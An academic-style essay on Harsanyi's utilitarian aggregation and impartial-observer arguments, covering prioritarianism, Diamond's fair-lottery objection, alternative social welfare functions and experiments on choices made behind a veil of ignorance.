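Broome gives a different defence in his chapter of the collection by Fleurbaey and colleagues. He doubts that we have a clear idea of *how much* better one life is than another before we construct one. Suppose Ann would accept one chance of moving from B up to A in exchange for two chances of dropping from B to C. We would naturally say that the gain is twice as large as the loss, just as we say that one object is twice as heavy as another if it balances two of them on a pair of scales. We could use the square of an object's weight instead, but that would be less natural. If we build our measure of well-being from gambles in this way, Bernoulli's hypothesis is true because of how we have defined the units.

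The objection that people may reasonably be cautious about their well-being then no longer holds, because it depends on our already having a measure of well-being. Broome acknowledges that the choice of measure has moral consequences, since a utilitarian who adopts this one will act to maximise the total on it. He thinks this is acceptable unless someone has a clear rival measure, and he believes nobody does.

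### Greaves on the meaning of well-being

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, develops this idea into a defence of Harsanyi. She imagines a team moving cubic packages through doorways of various widths. Someone asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but if it means twice the volume, the doorway needs to be only about 1.26 times as wide. We can tell from ordinary talk about size which of two cubes is bigger, but not what "twice as big" means.

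Greaves thinks that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate when the classical utilitarians used it. Their usage settled which lives were better than others and some rough comparisons of amounts, such as that $100 does more for someone very poor than for someone comfortable, but it did not determine an exact scale. Harsanyi could therefore stipulate that differences in well-being are differences in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Given this definition, his theorems show that utilitarianism is true if their premises are true.

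She compares this to what happened to the word "mass" after Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity. Physicists found that two different quantities fitted the older usage about equally well, and textbook writers had to choose one. Such a choice makes a word more precise. But announcing that "the eradication of poverty" now means owning a powerful particle accelerator, and then claiming success, would contradict what people already meant.

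Greaves thinks Harsanyi and Sen talked past each other because they disagreed about what gives a word its meaning. Harsanyi may have thought that a quantity has to be tied to a procedure for measuring it. Sen thought that we can know amounts of welfare by reflecting on them. He imagined someone, asked to justify his welfare numbers, replying that they "reflect my introspection on the subject as do yours". Greaves rejects both views. Requiring a measurement procedure would exclude much of physics, because nobody can define mass by measurement without using other theoretical terms, such as force. Against Sen, she denies that feeling sure a word has an exact meaning gives it one.

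Another scale might fit the word "well-being" better than one built from choices among gambles. If happiness turned out to depend on the level of a hormone, for example, we could measure well-being by that level, a natural physical quantity. But the hormone might rise a great deal between two states that people consider almost equally good. The gamble-based scale at least reflects how much a change matters to the person. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" either always meant the gamble-based scale or was indeterminate between that scale and others.

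She acknowledges that her defence has limits. She sets aside comparisons between people, assumes that Harsanyi's premises are true, and accepts that his theorems establish only a weighted form of utilitarianism. Her argument works best against the charge that Harsanyi changed the subject, and it doesn't show that a prioritarian ranks societies wrongly.

In the table for X and Y, a prioritarian says Ann and Bob have a well-being of 9 and 1 in X and 4 each in Y. A follower of Greaves says they have 3 and 1 in X and 2 each in Y. Both rank X and Y equally, and they would agree about every other choice too, unless the prioritarian wants society to be more cautious on people's behalf than people are for themselves.

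### Adding a second square root

Suppose that utility does measure well-being, so that Ann, Bob and Cal have 10, 6 and 2 units of well-being in arrangement P. Someone who still thinks Cal's gains matter more can take the square root of each utility before averaging. The adviser who wrongly counted people's aversion to risk twice did the same calculation, but here the reason is a moral judgement about the worse off.

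| | Ann | Bob | Cal | Mean | Equal income exactly as good | Total of equal incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6 | $36,000 | $108,000 |
| Square root of utility | 3.16 | 2.45 | 1.41 | 2.34 | $30,100 | $90,300 |

P's total income is $140,000, so with the second square root it would be worth giving up almost $50,000 of it to make incomes equal, instead of $32,000.

The rule also allows much more waste. Suppose the government again takes $64,000 from Ann to help Cal. Under the plain average, the transfer is an improvement only if at least $32,000 reaches him. With the second square root, about $16,500 is enough, so nearly three-quarters of the money can be lost.

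These results may appeal to people who find the plain average too harsh, but under uncertainty the rule can conflict with everyone's preferences. Suppose a coin toss will give everyone a utility of 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Each person has an expected utility of 5, so each prefers the toss to a certain utility of 4.5. The square roots of the two possible results are about 3.16 and 0, which average 1.58. The square root of 4.5 is about 2.12, so the rule ranks the certain 4.5 above the toss. It does the same for any certain utility above 2.5.

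The rule therefore violates ex ante Pareto, the condition that a prospect is better if everyone expects to do better from it. An egalitarian who penalises gaps would not object to this toss, because everyone is equally well off whichever way the coin lands. The conflict arises even with only one person. If Ann lived alone and preferred the toss, a prioritarian choosing for her would still select the 4.5.

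### Rejecting ex ante Pareto

A prioritarian could try to keep the condition by calculating each person's expected utility first and taking square roots afterwards. Everyone expects 5 from the toss, so it now scores √5 and ranks above the certain 4.5. But this rule breaks the expected-utility axioms for society, as multiplying people's expected utilities did. Suppose a toss gives Ann 9 and Bob 1 on heads, and the reverse on tails. Each again expects 5, so the rule ranks the toss above a certain 4.5 for both, even though either final result scores only 2 and the certain 4.5 scores 2.12.

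Many prioritarians therefore take square roots of the final results and keep the Pareto condition only for final outcomes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite Wlodek Rabinowicz and Adler among the writers who reject the condition for uncertain prospects.

Prioritarians defend their view by distinguishing how good a benefit is for a person from how much it matters morally. In the toss between 10 and 0, going from 0 to 4.5 is a smaller benefit for Ann than going from 4.5 to 10. But by the square-root rule, the smaller benefit has a moral value of 2.12 and the larger one 1.04. The option with the highest expected utility is best for Ann, but a prioritarian wants to maximise expected moral value.

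This position is consistent, but it is hard to justify to the people affected. They all want the toss, and their utilities already reflect how much they dislike risk. Appealing to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle of deciding as one would with full information doesn't help, because we would choose the toss if we knew the coin would land heads and the certain 4.5 if we knew it would land tails. The principle supports the egalitarian's refusal of an unequal toss because someone is sure to lose whichever way the coin lands, but in this case nobody has to lose for somebody else to win.

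### One person's risks and two people's claims

Rawls also objected more generally to treating society like a single person who faces risks. In *A Theory of Justice*, he argued that utilitarianism takes a principle that is reasonable within one life and extends it to a whole society. Ann may accept a painful operation now for better health later, because she will enjoy the benefit. But if Bob suffers for Ann's benefit, that benefit does not compensate him. Philosophers call this the objection from the separateness of persons.

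The philosopher Thomas Nagel raised a similar objection and gave an example that many prioritarians use. A family has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. They can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit (1997) put illustrative figures on the choice in *Equality and Priority*.

| | First child | Second child | Total | Sum of square roots |
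|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 | 7.63 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 | 8.00 |

Nagel thought that helping the second child was more urgent, even though the first child had more to gain. The plain total favours the suburb. So does the sum of square roots, because it gives the second child too little extra weight for a gain of one unit to outweigh the first child's gain of five. If we instead add up −1 divided by each child's well-being, which gives more weight to the worse off, the city wins narrowly, with −0.150 against −0.151 for the suburb. Parfit warned that such figures suggest more precision than there could be. Still, they show that a prioritarian who agrees with Nagel needs to give a great deal of extra weight to the worse off. The more weight the rule gives them, the more often it will override people's own choices about risk.

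Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, used the separateness of persons against prioritarianism itself. They compared a choice for one person with a choice between two. Suppose a woman will soon develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability. She can take one of two treatments in advance, and each helps with only one of the impairments. To put numbers on this, say the first treatment would raise her utility from 2 to 4 if the impairment is severe, and the second would raise it from 8 to 10 if it is slight. Each treatment gives her an expected gain of 1, so she is indifferent, and a stranger choosing for her has no reason to prefer either one.

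Suppose instead that one person will certainly have the severe impairment and another the slight one, and the stranger can treat only one of them. Many people think the stranger should help the person with the severe impairment, who is much worse off. With square roots, going from 2 to 4 is worth 0.59 and going from 8 to 10 is worth 0.33. A prioritarian therefore helps the worse-off person, but for the same reason also favours treating the severe impairment in the first case. A utilitarian is indifferent in both cases. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that prioritarianism gives one person's possible bad result the same extra weight as the claim of someone who is worse off than another person.

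On the view they prefer, the right choice depends on the strength of people's competing claims. The strength of a person's claim depends partly on how that person fares compared with those whose interests conflict with theirs. The coin toss between 10 for everyone and 0 for everyone involves no competing claims, so this view permits the toss that everybody wants. It also explains why Bob's low level in X matters when we decide between X and Y.

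The view conflicts with ex ante Pareto in other cases, though. Suppose exactly one of two people will have the severe impairment, but neither knows who, and both must get the same treatment in advance. If the treatment for the slight impairment would now raise utility from 8 to 10.2, each person's expected gain is 1.1 from that treatment and 1 from the treatment for the severe impairment, so both prefer the former. But if they get it, one of them is certain to end up with only 2, and that person will have a stronger claim than the other. Someone who follows competing claims may therefore overrule a shared preference when somebody is sure to lose, which is when the argument from full information applies.

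Prioritarians have not accepted the criticism. Porter argues in *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) that giving priority to the worse off is a plausible response to the separateness of persons, since it means a large gain to one person does not simply cancel a smaller loss to another. He concedes that the view may disregard the unity of a single life, but he thinks this doesn't straightforwardly count against it as an account of distributive justice, which concerns how to share benefits between people. His reply defends the view when several people's interests conflict, but it gives no reason to overrule someone who lives alone and wants to take a risk.

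Prioritarians and egalitarians have also continued to debate who can be worse off than whom. Otsuka later found a case where one outcome seems better than another and prioritarianism can explain why, but egalitarianism apparently can't. O'Brien (2026) challenges prioritarianism's apparent advantage in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*.

The separateness objection bears more directly on Harsanyi's impartial observer than on his aggregation theorem, because the observer treats other people's lives as possible futures of her own. The theorem has no such observer and derives the sum of utilities only from assumptions about individual preferences and rational choice for society. Someone who accepts the objection still has to say which of these assumptions is false. The natural one to reject is ex ante Pareto, because it lets each person's chance of winning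 outweigh the fact that someone will lose.

### Whether a veil of ignorance can give priority to the less able

Some critics conclude more broadly that imagining a choice made in ignorance of one's identity is the wrong way to think about justice. In *The Veil of Ignorance Violates Priority*, Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2008) completed Harsanyi's model by adding information that allows objective comparisons between people. They also modelled the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's version, in which people behind a veil of ignorance decide how much insurance to buy against disability. Both models recommend distributions of wealth that conflict with giving priority to the less able. In an earlier version, *Objectivity, priority, and the veil of ignorance* (2005), they described this as a conflict with priority for the disabled.

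The earlier case of Cal, whose disability halves the utility he gets from any income, shows how such a conflict can arise. Maximizing the plain average gives him only $12,000 of the $108,000. Applying a curve to the utilities before adding them up raises his share, but a moderate curve still leaves him with less than the others.

| What the rule maximises | Income of Ann and of Bob | Income of Cal |
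|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | $48,000 | $12,000 |
| Sum of square roots of utility | $41,100 | $25,900 |
| Sum of logarithms of utility | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| Sum of −1/utility | $30,100 | $47,800 |

With logarithms, halving Cal's utility lowers his score by the same amount at every income, so his disability makes no difference to the best division. He gets more money than the others only with steeper curves. Harsanyi's observer can't use any of these curves if the utilities already express her attitude to risk, because maximising expected utility requires her to average the utilities without transforming them.

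Moreno-Ternero and Roemer conclude that we should reject the veil of ignorance as a way of finding out what justice requires. This doesn't follow from their result alone, because one could instead reject priority for the less able. Harsanyi would have rejected that priority, as he did when he favoured mathematics lessons for the gifted student over remedial training. But someone who is more confident that Cal shouldn't get the least money than that choices made under ignorance determine what is just has good reason to agree with Moreno-Ternero and Roemer.

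Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on Impartiality and Prioritarianism* (2016) summarises an article in which Moehler argues that the veil of ignorance expresses an ideal of impartiality not essentially different from Kant's, and that it does not generally rule out giving priority to the worse off. Whether it does depends on the decision rule and on what the chooser knows, as the contrast between Rawls's parties and Harsanyi's observer shows.

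The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a decision rule between those of Rawls and Harsanyi. A person who follows it starts from the worst result and gives the chance of improving on it less weight than its probability. If an even chance of doing better counts as only a quarter, situation X, with utilities of 9 and 1, has a value of 1 + 0.25 × 8 = 3, so an observer prefers Y, where everyone has 4. People with this attitude would value the toss between 10 for everyone and 0 for everyone at 2.5, and would themselves prefer a certain 4.5. Society would then be no more cautious than its members. However, the rule violates the independence axiom, so Harsanyi would have called it irrational.

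Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, points out that Buchak extends a principle of choice for one person to the distribution of benefits in society. She equates the attitude people take to risk within a life with the priority society gives to different social positions. Rawls criticised extensions of this kind for their counterintuitive implications, which Buchak claims to avoid. Her approach gives the worse off more weight than Harsanyi's does, but the amount depends on how much risk people would accept for themselves. If everyone were willing to take enough risk, Bob would again be left with 1 so that Ann could have 9.

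## Checking the result against fair lotteries

Harsanyi's average is the same whether people get their shares through a fair draw or favouritism. Diamond (1967) objected to this in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short comment on the aggregation theorem, and the objection also applies to the impartial-observer argument.

In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) give the example of a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally badly, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Each has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. If the hospital gives the kidney to Ann, the average is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If it tosses a fair coin, Ann and Bob each have an expected utility of 0.5, so the average is again 0.5. Yet many people think the hospital should toss the coin, because this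 gives Bob what Diamond called a "fair shake".

### The axiom Diamond rejects

The tie follows from the expected-utility axioms for society, in particular independence. In outcome (1,0) Ann gets the kidney, and in (0,1) Bob does. These outcomes are equally good because Ann and Bob matter equally. By independence, replacing one part of a gamble with something equally good leaves the gamble as good as it was. So we can replace (0,1) with (1,0) on tails without making the coin toss better or worse. The toss then gives (1,0) on both heads and tails, which amounts to giving the kidney to Ann.

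This reasoning is hard to fault when only one person is involved. If Ann likes tea and coffee equally, she gains nothing by tossing a coin between them. Diamond thought that independence might hold for individuals and still fail for society, because a toss between two people also gives the loser a chance. His objection does not challenge the individualism postulate. Ann would rather have the kidney for certain and Bob would rather have the toss, so favouring the toss does not overrule a preference that everyone shares.

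Utilitarians can also accept some reasons for drawing lots. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of Holmes, a seaman who had helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have chosen the victims by lot, partly to "guard against partiality and oppression". This reason concerns consequences, since people who choose freely may favour their friends or take bribes. Diamond's objection needs a case where a coin toss seems better even without that danger.

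### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi replied in his 1975 paper on nonlinear social welfare functions that a society has to be at least as rational as its members, so if they must satisfy independence, so must society. Ma and Safra disagree in *Fairness and Utilitarianism without Independence* (2016). They think the rules for social choice should come from social norms such as fairness, not from the behaviour of individuals. Harsanyi's inference seems to assume that a preference for tossing coins between equally good options is as pointless for a society as it is for Ann with her tea and coffee, which Diamond denies.

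Harsanyi also doubted that lotteries make anything fairer. Even if they did, he argued, society would not need to hold one, because accidents of birth and life history already distribute talents and misfortunes at random. He asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be any fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If a government could use genetic engineering to reshuffle everyone's genes at random, few people would call the new distribution fairer than the old one.

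Epstein and Segal agree with him about the genes. They think a natural lottery is as good as an artificial one, so adding a second lottery achieves nothing. They point out that the example is more awkward for Harsanyi, because a random reshuffle leaves the expected average unchanged and a utilitarian should be indifferent to it, as Sen had noted. In another of their examples, organ transplants cost nothing and carry no risk. When someone's organ fails, the government could pick a person at random and force the two to swap. The number of healthy organs stays the same, so the plain average gives no reason to object.

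These cases show that a follower of Diamond need not want to randomise everything, but they don't settle which accidents of nature count as lotteries already held. Suppose the hospital gives the kidney to Ann because she has green eyes and Bob's are blue. Harsanyi could say that Bob might have been born with green eyes, so he had his chance. Epstein and Segal discuss a similar rule for military conscription, and admit that their theory leaves open when to start counting chances. If we start before birth, a rule that favours any group people are born into is as fair as a coin toss. That is a strong reason not to accept Harsanyi's reply as it stands.

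### Equal chances and equal results

Diamond's case concerns people's chances. In *Weighing Goods*, Broome gave a case in which the chances are equal throughout and only the results differ. Trautmann calls the concern in Diamond's case "process fairness" and the concern in Broome's "outcome fairness."

Suppose Ann and Bob each need a kidney, and a coin toss decides who gets one. In a one-winner toss, Ann gets a kidney on heads and Bob gets it on tails. In a shared toss, both get a kidney on heads and neither does on tails.

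| Policy | Heads | Tails | Each person's expected utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney to Ann | (1,0) | (1,0) | Ann 1, Bob 0 | 0.5 |
| One-winner toss | (1,0) | (0,1) | 0.5 each | 0.5 |
| Shared toss | (1,1) | (0,0) | 0.5 each | 0.5 |

Harsanyi's rule ranks all three policies equally. Someone who cares about equal chances prefers either toss to giving the kidney to Ann, but is indifferent between the tosses. Someone who cares about equal results prefers the shared toss to the other two policies and is indifferent between those, since each leaves one person with a kidney and the other without. So a person can accept Diamond's objection and reject Broome's, or the reverse, and a theory that meets one objection may not meet the other.

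### A quadratic social welfare function

Epstein and Segal give up independence for society and keep the rest of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. Individuals still satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and society still satisfies continuity and the Pareto condition for prospects. In place of independence they put two requirements about prospects that are equally good for society:

- Mixture symmetry: a one-third chance of the first prospect with a two-thirds chance of the second is as good as the same gamble with the odds reversed, and likewise for any other odds.
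- Randomisation preference: if someone prefers the first prospect and someone else prefers the second, an even chance of each is better than either of them for certain.

They prove that social welfare must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, meaning one that contains squares and products but no higher powers. For two people treated alike, with utilities that are never negative, a simple version is

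W = λ(a² + b²) + 2ab

where a and b are Ann's and Bob's expected utilities and λ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Let λ be 0.5. Giving the kidney to Ann scores 0.5 × (1 + 0) + 0 = 0.5. With a fair coin a and b are both 0.5, and the score is 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.25) + 2 × 0.25 = 0.75. The coin wins, and it does so for every permitted value of λ. If λ were 1, the formula would become (a + b)², which ranks prospects exactly as the sum does. Adding independence back has the same effect, since no one who accepts it can prefer the toss.

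The function favours equal chances. Both tosses score 0.75, because the formula uses only Ann's and Bob's expected utilities. The function can also change the ranking of outcomes that involve no chance. In the earlier example, Ann and Bob have 9 and 1 in situation X and 4 each in situation Y. With λ at 0.5, X scores 59 and Y scores 48, but Y scores higher than X once λ falls below 0.28.

Epstein and Segal point out that this version requires more information about utility than a plain sum does, because the zero point now matters. If λ is 0, the formula is twice the product of the utilities, so X scores 18 and Y scores 32. Adding 10 to everyone's utility reverses the ranking, with X scoring 2 × 19 × 11 = 418 and Y scoring 2 × 14 × 14 = 392.

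Any rule that rewards tossing coins faces a well-known objection. Suppose the coin comes down heads and Ann wins. If the hospital then looks at the choice afresh, giving her the kidney scores 0.5 and another toss scores 0.75, so it should toss again. The same reasoning applies after every toss, so nobody ever gets the kidney.

Epstein and Segal reply that the hospital should judge the plan as a whole rather than look at the choice afresh after the toss, because Bob has had his chance. A plan to toss once, and again only if Ann wins, gives her a 25 per cent chance and Bob a 75 per cent chance. That plan scores about 0.69, worse than the 0.75 for a single toss, so the hospital has no reason to toss again.

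The reply works, but it makes later decisions depend on chances that have already passed. In one of their examples, two people compete for a unit of health worth 10 units of utility, and there are also two units of money to share. One unit of money adds 2 to a person's utility and two units add 3. Social welfare is the product of the utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 7. After the toss, the winner has 12 and the loser has 2, with a product of 24. Giving both units of money to the loser would raise the product to 10 × 3 = 30, but a society that sticks to its plan won't do this. People who care only about chances may accept that, but someone who cares about results will wonder why the loser doesn't get more help.

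### Real chances and imagined ones

Harsanyi's observer treats her imaginary chance of being each person like the real risks in that person's life, so only the overall probability of each result counts. When Ann is sure to get the kidney, the observer has a one-half chance of being Ann and having it. When the hospital tosses a coin, the observer has a one-quarter chance of being Ann and winning and a one-quarter chance of being Bob and winning. Her overall chance of getting a kidney is one half in both cases.

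Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, published the following year, let her treat the two kinds of risk differently. They keep the acceptance principle. They also keep independence, but apply it separately to the lotteries that each party faces: individuals satisfy it for the real lotteries in their lives, and the observer satisfies it for the imaginary lottery over whom she will be. Given a further technical condition about the range of people's preferences, she must then rank policies by a formula they call generalised utilitarianism. With equal chances of being Ann or Bob, and the same curve for both, it is

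V = ½φ(a) + ½φ(b)

where a and b are again expected utilities and φ is some increasing function. If φ is the square root, giving the kidney to Ann scores half of 1 plus half of 0, or 0.5. Either toss scores √0.5, or about 0.71. So this observer also favours equal chances and is indifferent about whether the results are equal.

This approach drops the assumption that only overall probabilities matter. In an earlier paper, *Accidents of Birth, Life Chances and the Impartial Observer*, Grant, Kajii and Polak describe their approach as dropping this "reduction" axiom and keeping independence, which others had blamed for the trouble. That is accurate for the observer's choice among identities, but her ranking of *policies* still violates independence, as does the prioritarian rule that takes square roots of expected utilities. Anyone who thinks, as Harsanyi did, that society's ranking of prospects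 must satisfy independence will find this rule no better than the quadratic one.

To get the plain average back, we have to assume that the observer treats an imaginary chance of being someone else as equivalent to a real chance of a different outcome. In one option, she is Ann for certain, and a fair coin decides whether Ann or Bob gets the kidney. In another, she has an even chance of being Ann or Bob, and Ann is sure to get it. The first option is worth φ(0.5) to her and the second ½φ(1) + ½φ(0). If she is indifferent between such options in every case, φ must be a straight line, and the formula reduces to an average of utilities.

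Ma and Safra show how much depends on this indifference. They don't assume independence for anyone. Their fairness axiom says only that when two people disagree about two policies, a lottery between the policies is no worse than whichever of them the observer likes less. Together with a stronger acceptance principle, impartiality and indifference between the two kinds of risk, this is enough to make her a utilitarian. Anyone who thinks the toss is strictly better must therefore reject at least one of these assumptions, and Ma and Safra conclude that the indifference has to go. (Their impartiality axiom also treats everyone's best outcome as equally good and everyone's worst as equally bad, which a critic could dispute for the same reasons as relative utilitarianism.)

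Harsanyi defends this indifference by appealing to a "great biological lottery", which is hard to reconcile with his own account of the observer. He justifies the observer's equal chances on moral grounds, so the probability of 1/n doesn't describe a lottery that took place. A coin toss would have given Bob a real chance at the kidney, but the hospital can't tell him that he had one before he was born, because he never had a real chance of being Ann.

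### The equal distribution that would be as good

Neither of these repairs helps with Broome's case. *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2011) discusses an objection by Fleurbaey that illustrates this. Suppose the hospital could give Ann and Bob a compromise treatment that each considers exactly as good as an even chance of the kidney. Both would have a utility of 0.5 for certain. A generalised utilitarian gives the treatment the same score as the one-winner toss, although the toss is certain to leave one of them with nothing.

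In Fleurbaey's alternative, we first find, for each possible outcome, the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it. We then take the expected value of those levels. With the square root as φ again, the outcome (1,0) has an average square root of 0.5. Two people with a utility of 0.25 each also have an average square root of 0.5, so 0.25 is the equally distributed equivalent of (1,0).

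| Rule | Kidney to Ann | One-winner toss | Shared toss | Compromise treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Quadratic, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Generalised utilitarian, square root | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Equally distributed equivalent, square root | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only scores in the same row can be compared. Fleurbaey's rule favours equal results but does not favour the coin in Diamond's example. It can't, because it first values each outcome without regard to its chances and then combines those values, and Bradley and Stefánsson point out that no rule of this kind can favour the coin.

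This rule keeps independence for society's ranking of prospects and gives up the ex ante Pareto condition. Ann and Bob would both prefer the earlier toss, with 2.2 for the winner and nothing for the loser, to a guaranteed utility of 1, but the rule ranks the toss lower because either result has an equally distributed equivalent of only 0.55. Where everyone does equally well, however, the rule follows people's own preferences. Unlike the square-root version of prioritarianism, it ranks a toss between 10 for everyone and 0 for everyone above a guaranteed 4.5 for everyone. This is an advantage for people who are moved by the gap between Ann and Bob and not by low levels as such.

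Grant and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that the observer satisfies independence directly for real lotteries, but for lotteries over identity only when the outcome is already settled. If she must also satisfy it for identity lotteries when the outcome is uncertain, she meets the axioms for generalised utilitarianism too. The plain average is then the only rule left when there are three or more people and their preferences meet some mild conditions, though there are exceptions with two people.

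Joining the two sets of axioms leads back to Harsanyi, so answering both objections requires another method, such as mixing scores. One such rule averages Fleurbaey's score with the equally distributed equivalent of what Ann and Bob *expect*, which is 0.25 if the kidney goes to Ann and 0.5 for either toss. Giving the kidney to Ann then scores 0.25, the one-winner toss 0.375 and the shared toss 0.5, which is the order that someone with both concerns would want. But this rule breaks independence, because (1,0) and (0,1) score 0.25 each and the toss between them scores more. It also breaks ex ante Pareto, because it ranks a certain 0.4 for each person above the one-winner toss, from which both expect 0.5. Someone who finds Diamond and Broome equally convincing may have to give up both of the premises that Harsanyi relied on.

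### Putting fairness into the description of the outcome

Broome's proposal to count unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it also lets us keep every axiom here. If it matters how Ann came to have the kidney, then "Ann gets it after a fair toss" and "Ann gets it without a toss" are different outcomes, just as getting money honestly differs from getting it dishonestly. Suppose Bob is worse off by 0.2 when the hospital denies him a chance. Giving the kidney straight to Ann then yields (1,−0.2), which averages 0.4, while the toss still averages 0.5 and so is better. Independence no longer implies a tie, because neither side of the coin leads to (1,−0.2).

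As with all-inclusive utility, the danger is that no choice could now count against the theory, and in particular against independence. If an official preferred a coin loaded 60 to 40 in Ann's favour over a fair one, we could say that winning a loaded toss is a separate outcome with its own value. If the independence axiom can be made to fit every pattern of choices in this way, it gives no support to averaging utilities.

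Trautmann's remedy, stating in advance how people react to inequality, works here too. His model of process fairness makes each person's utility depend on the gap between the two people's expectations. With the earlier figures, a person loses 0.125 for each unit by which the other's expectation is higher and 0.0625 for each unit by which it is lower. Average utility is then about 0.41 if the kidney goes to Ann, 0.45 if a coin loaded three to one in her favour decides, and 0.5 if a fair coin decides. An official who chose the loaded coin would not be maximising this average, and appealing to special outcomes could not show that he was. If people instead mind gaps in results, giving the kidney to Ann and tossing a fair coin tie at 0.41, but the shared toss gets 0.5. Each version of the model therefore answers one objection but not the other.

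Another difficulty, harder to remove, is that the expected-utility construction includes gambles that give any outcome any probability. Suppose the outcome "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss that Bob could have won" has a probability of 1. Ann was then certain to get the kidney, so Bob could not have won, and the description contradicts itself. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that Diamond's point requires care in describing outcomes, but warn that it is an open question whether one can redescribe them without such contradictions.

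Bradley and Stefánsson therefore let people value chances directly, and ask which attitudes to risk would favour tossing a coin for the good over giving it to one person outright. Suppose each person values an even chance of the good as much as getting a fraction c of it for sure, and the planner considers giving all of it to one person as good as giving everyone a fraction e. If the planner looks first at what the lottery is worth to each person, the toss is better when c is greater than e. A utilitarian planner has an e of 0.5, so if Ann and Bob are cautious and c is 0.4, the planner should give the good to Ann. It is strange that their caution would justify this. Buchak's rule doesn't help either. If an even chance counts as only a quarter, both for individuals and for the distribution between them, c and e are both 0.25, and the toss is no better than giving the good to Ann. Bradley and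 Stefánsson find that such theories can favour the toss only under rather specific assumptions about how the planner's attitudes relate to everyone else's.

Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a theory that treats a chance as a good that people and planners can care about apart from what it leads to. A planner who wants such goods distributed equally will toss the coin. This explains Diamond's judgement without inventing a new outcome for each case, and they also use the theory to explain why people prefer known odds to unknown ones. But Harsanyi would let the chance count only if informed people wanted it for its own sake. Bob, who lost the toss and got no kidney, might say the chance was worth something to him or nothing.

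## Comparing the argument with what people choose

Harsanyi's theory is about what a rational person ought to choose, so an experiment alone can't refute it. If students behind a veil of ignorance ignore the average, he can answer that they reasoned badly. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, agree that majority support doesn't make a principle right. But they think theorists who test principles against their own intuitions should also consider other people's, since a well-paid professor's intuitions may be biased.

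Some of Harsanyi's claims are factual, though. He thought people make a moral judgement when they seriously imagine having an equal chance of being anyone, so what they choose in this exercise should mostly match their considered moral views. He also thought people are cautious about gambles because of how much the outcomes matter to them. And if people dislike unequal societies only because they might end up poor in one, an average of their utilities already accounts for their whole objection to inequality.

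### Groups that choose a principle

In 1987 Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey published the first of a series of experiments on choosing principles of income distribution behind a veil of ignorance. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer 1992) covers the whole series, which used students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In the basic version, five students discussed four principles: raise the lowest income as far as possible, maximise the average, maximise the average subject to a guaranteed floor, or maximise the average subject to a limit on the gap between top and bottom. If they agreed on one, the experimenters picked a distribution that satisfied it and gave each student a random place in it, which determined the student's pay.

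Of the 81 groups that made a choice, only one chose to maximise the lowest income and ten chose to maximise the average. About 78 per cent chose to maximise the average with a floor under the lowest income. In North America, the typical floor was a little above $10,000 a year. Some groups faced especially low minimum incomes or had to share losses from a $40 credit. The experimenters expected these changes to draw attention to the worst-off position, but hardly any groups responded by choosing to maximise the lowest income.

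These results count against the prediction that people behind a veil will apply maximin to incomes. (Rawls could reply that his parties choose institutions for life, with their basic liberties at stake.) They are much weaker evidence against Harsanyi, because the students could choose to maximise average *income*, and his observer maximises average *utility*. Suppose utility is again the square root of income in thousands of dollars, and compare three arrangements:

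| Incomes | Lowest income | Average income | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 36, 4 | 4 | 46.7 | 6.00 |
| 81, 36, 16 | 16 | 44.3 | 6.33 |
| 25, 25, 25 | 25 | 25 | 5.00 |

A group that sets a floor of $10,000 and then maximises average income will choose the second arrangement, and so will Harsanyi's observer. The two rules can still disagree, because the floor, taken literally, rules out an arrangement with a lowest income of $9,900 however rich it makes everyone else. It therefore violates continuity, as maximin does. But a vote for a floor doesn't show that the group would insist on it in such a case.

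The discussions suggest another reason for caution. Students worried that poor people would starve without an income floor and that a high floor would weaken the incentive to work, although in most sessions chance determined the incomes and nobody had to work for them. The students seem to have been judging economies they knew as well as the distributions in front of them.

Schokkaert and Tarroux describe an experiment by Traub and colleagues at the University of Hannover that avoids the problem of choosing between rules by having students rank 12 income distributions directly. Across four versions, 252 students took part, and the experimenters paid a few of them according to the rankings. The distribution with the highest average had incomes of 0, 30, 40, 125 and 125 thousand in its five places. Behind the veil, the median student ranked it above only one of the other 11. The favourites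 were (35, 35, 50, 55, 60) and (35, 35, 35, 45, 90), which have lower averages but the highest minimum.

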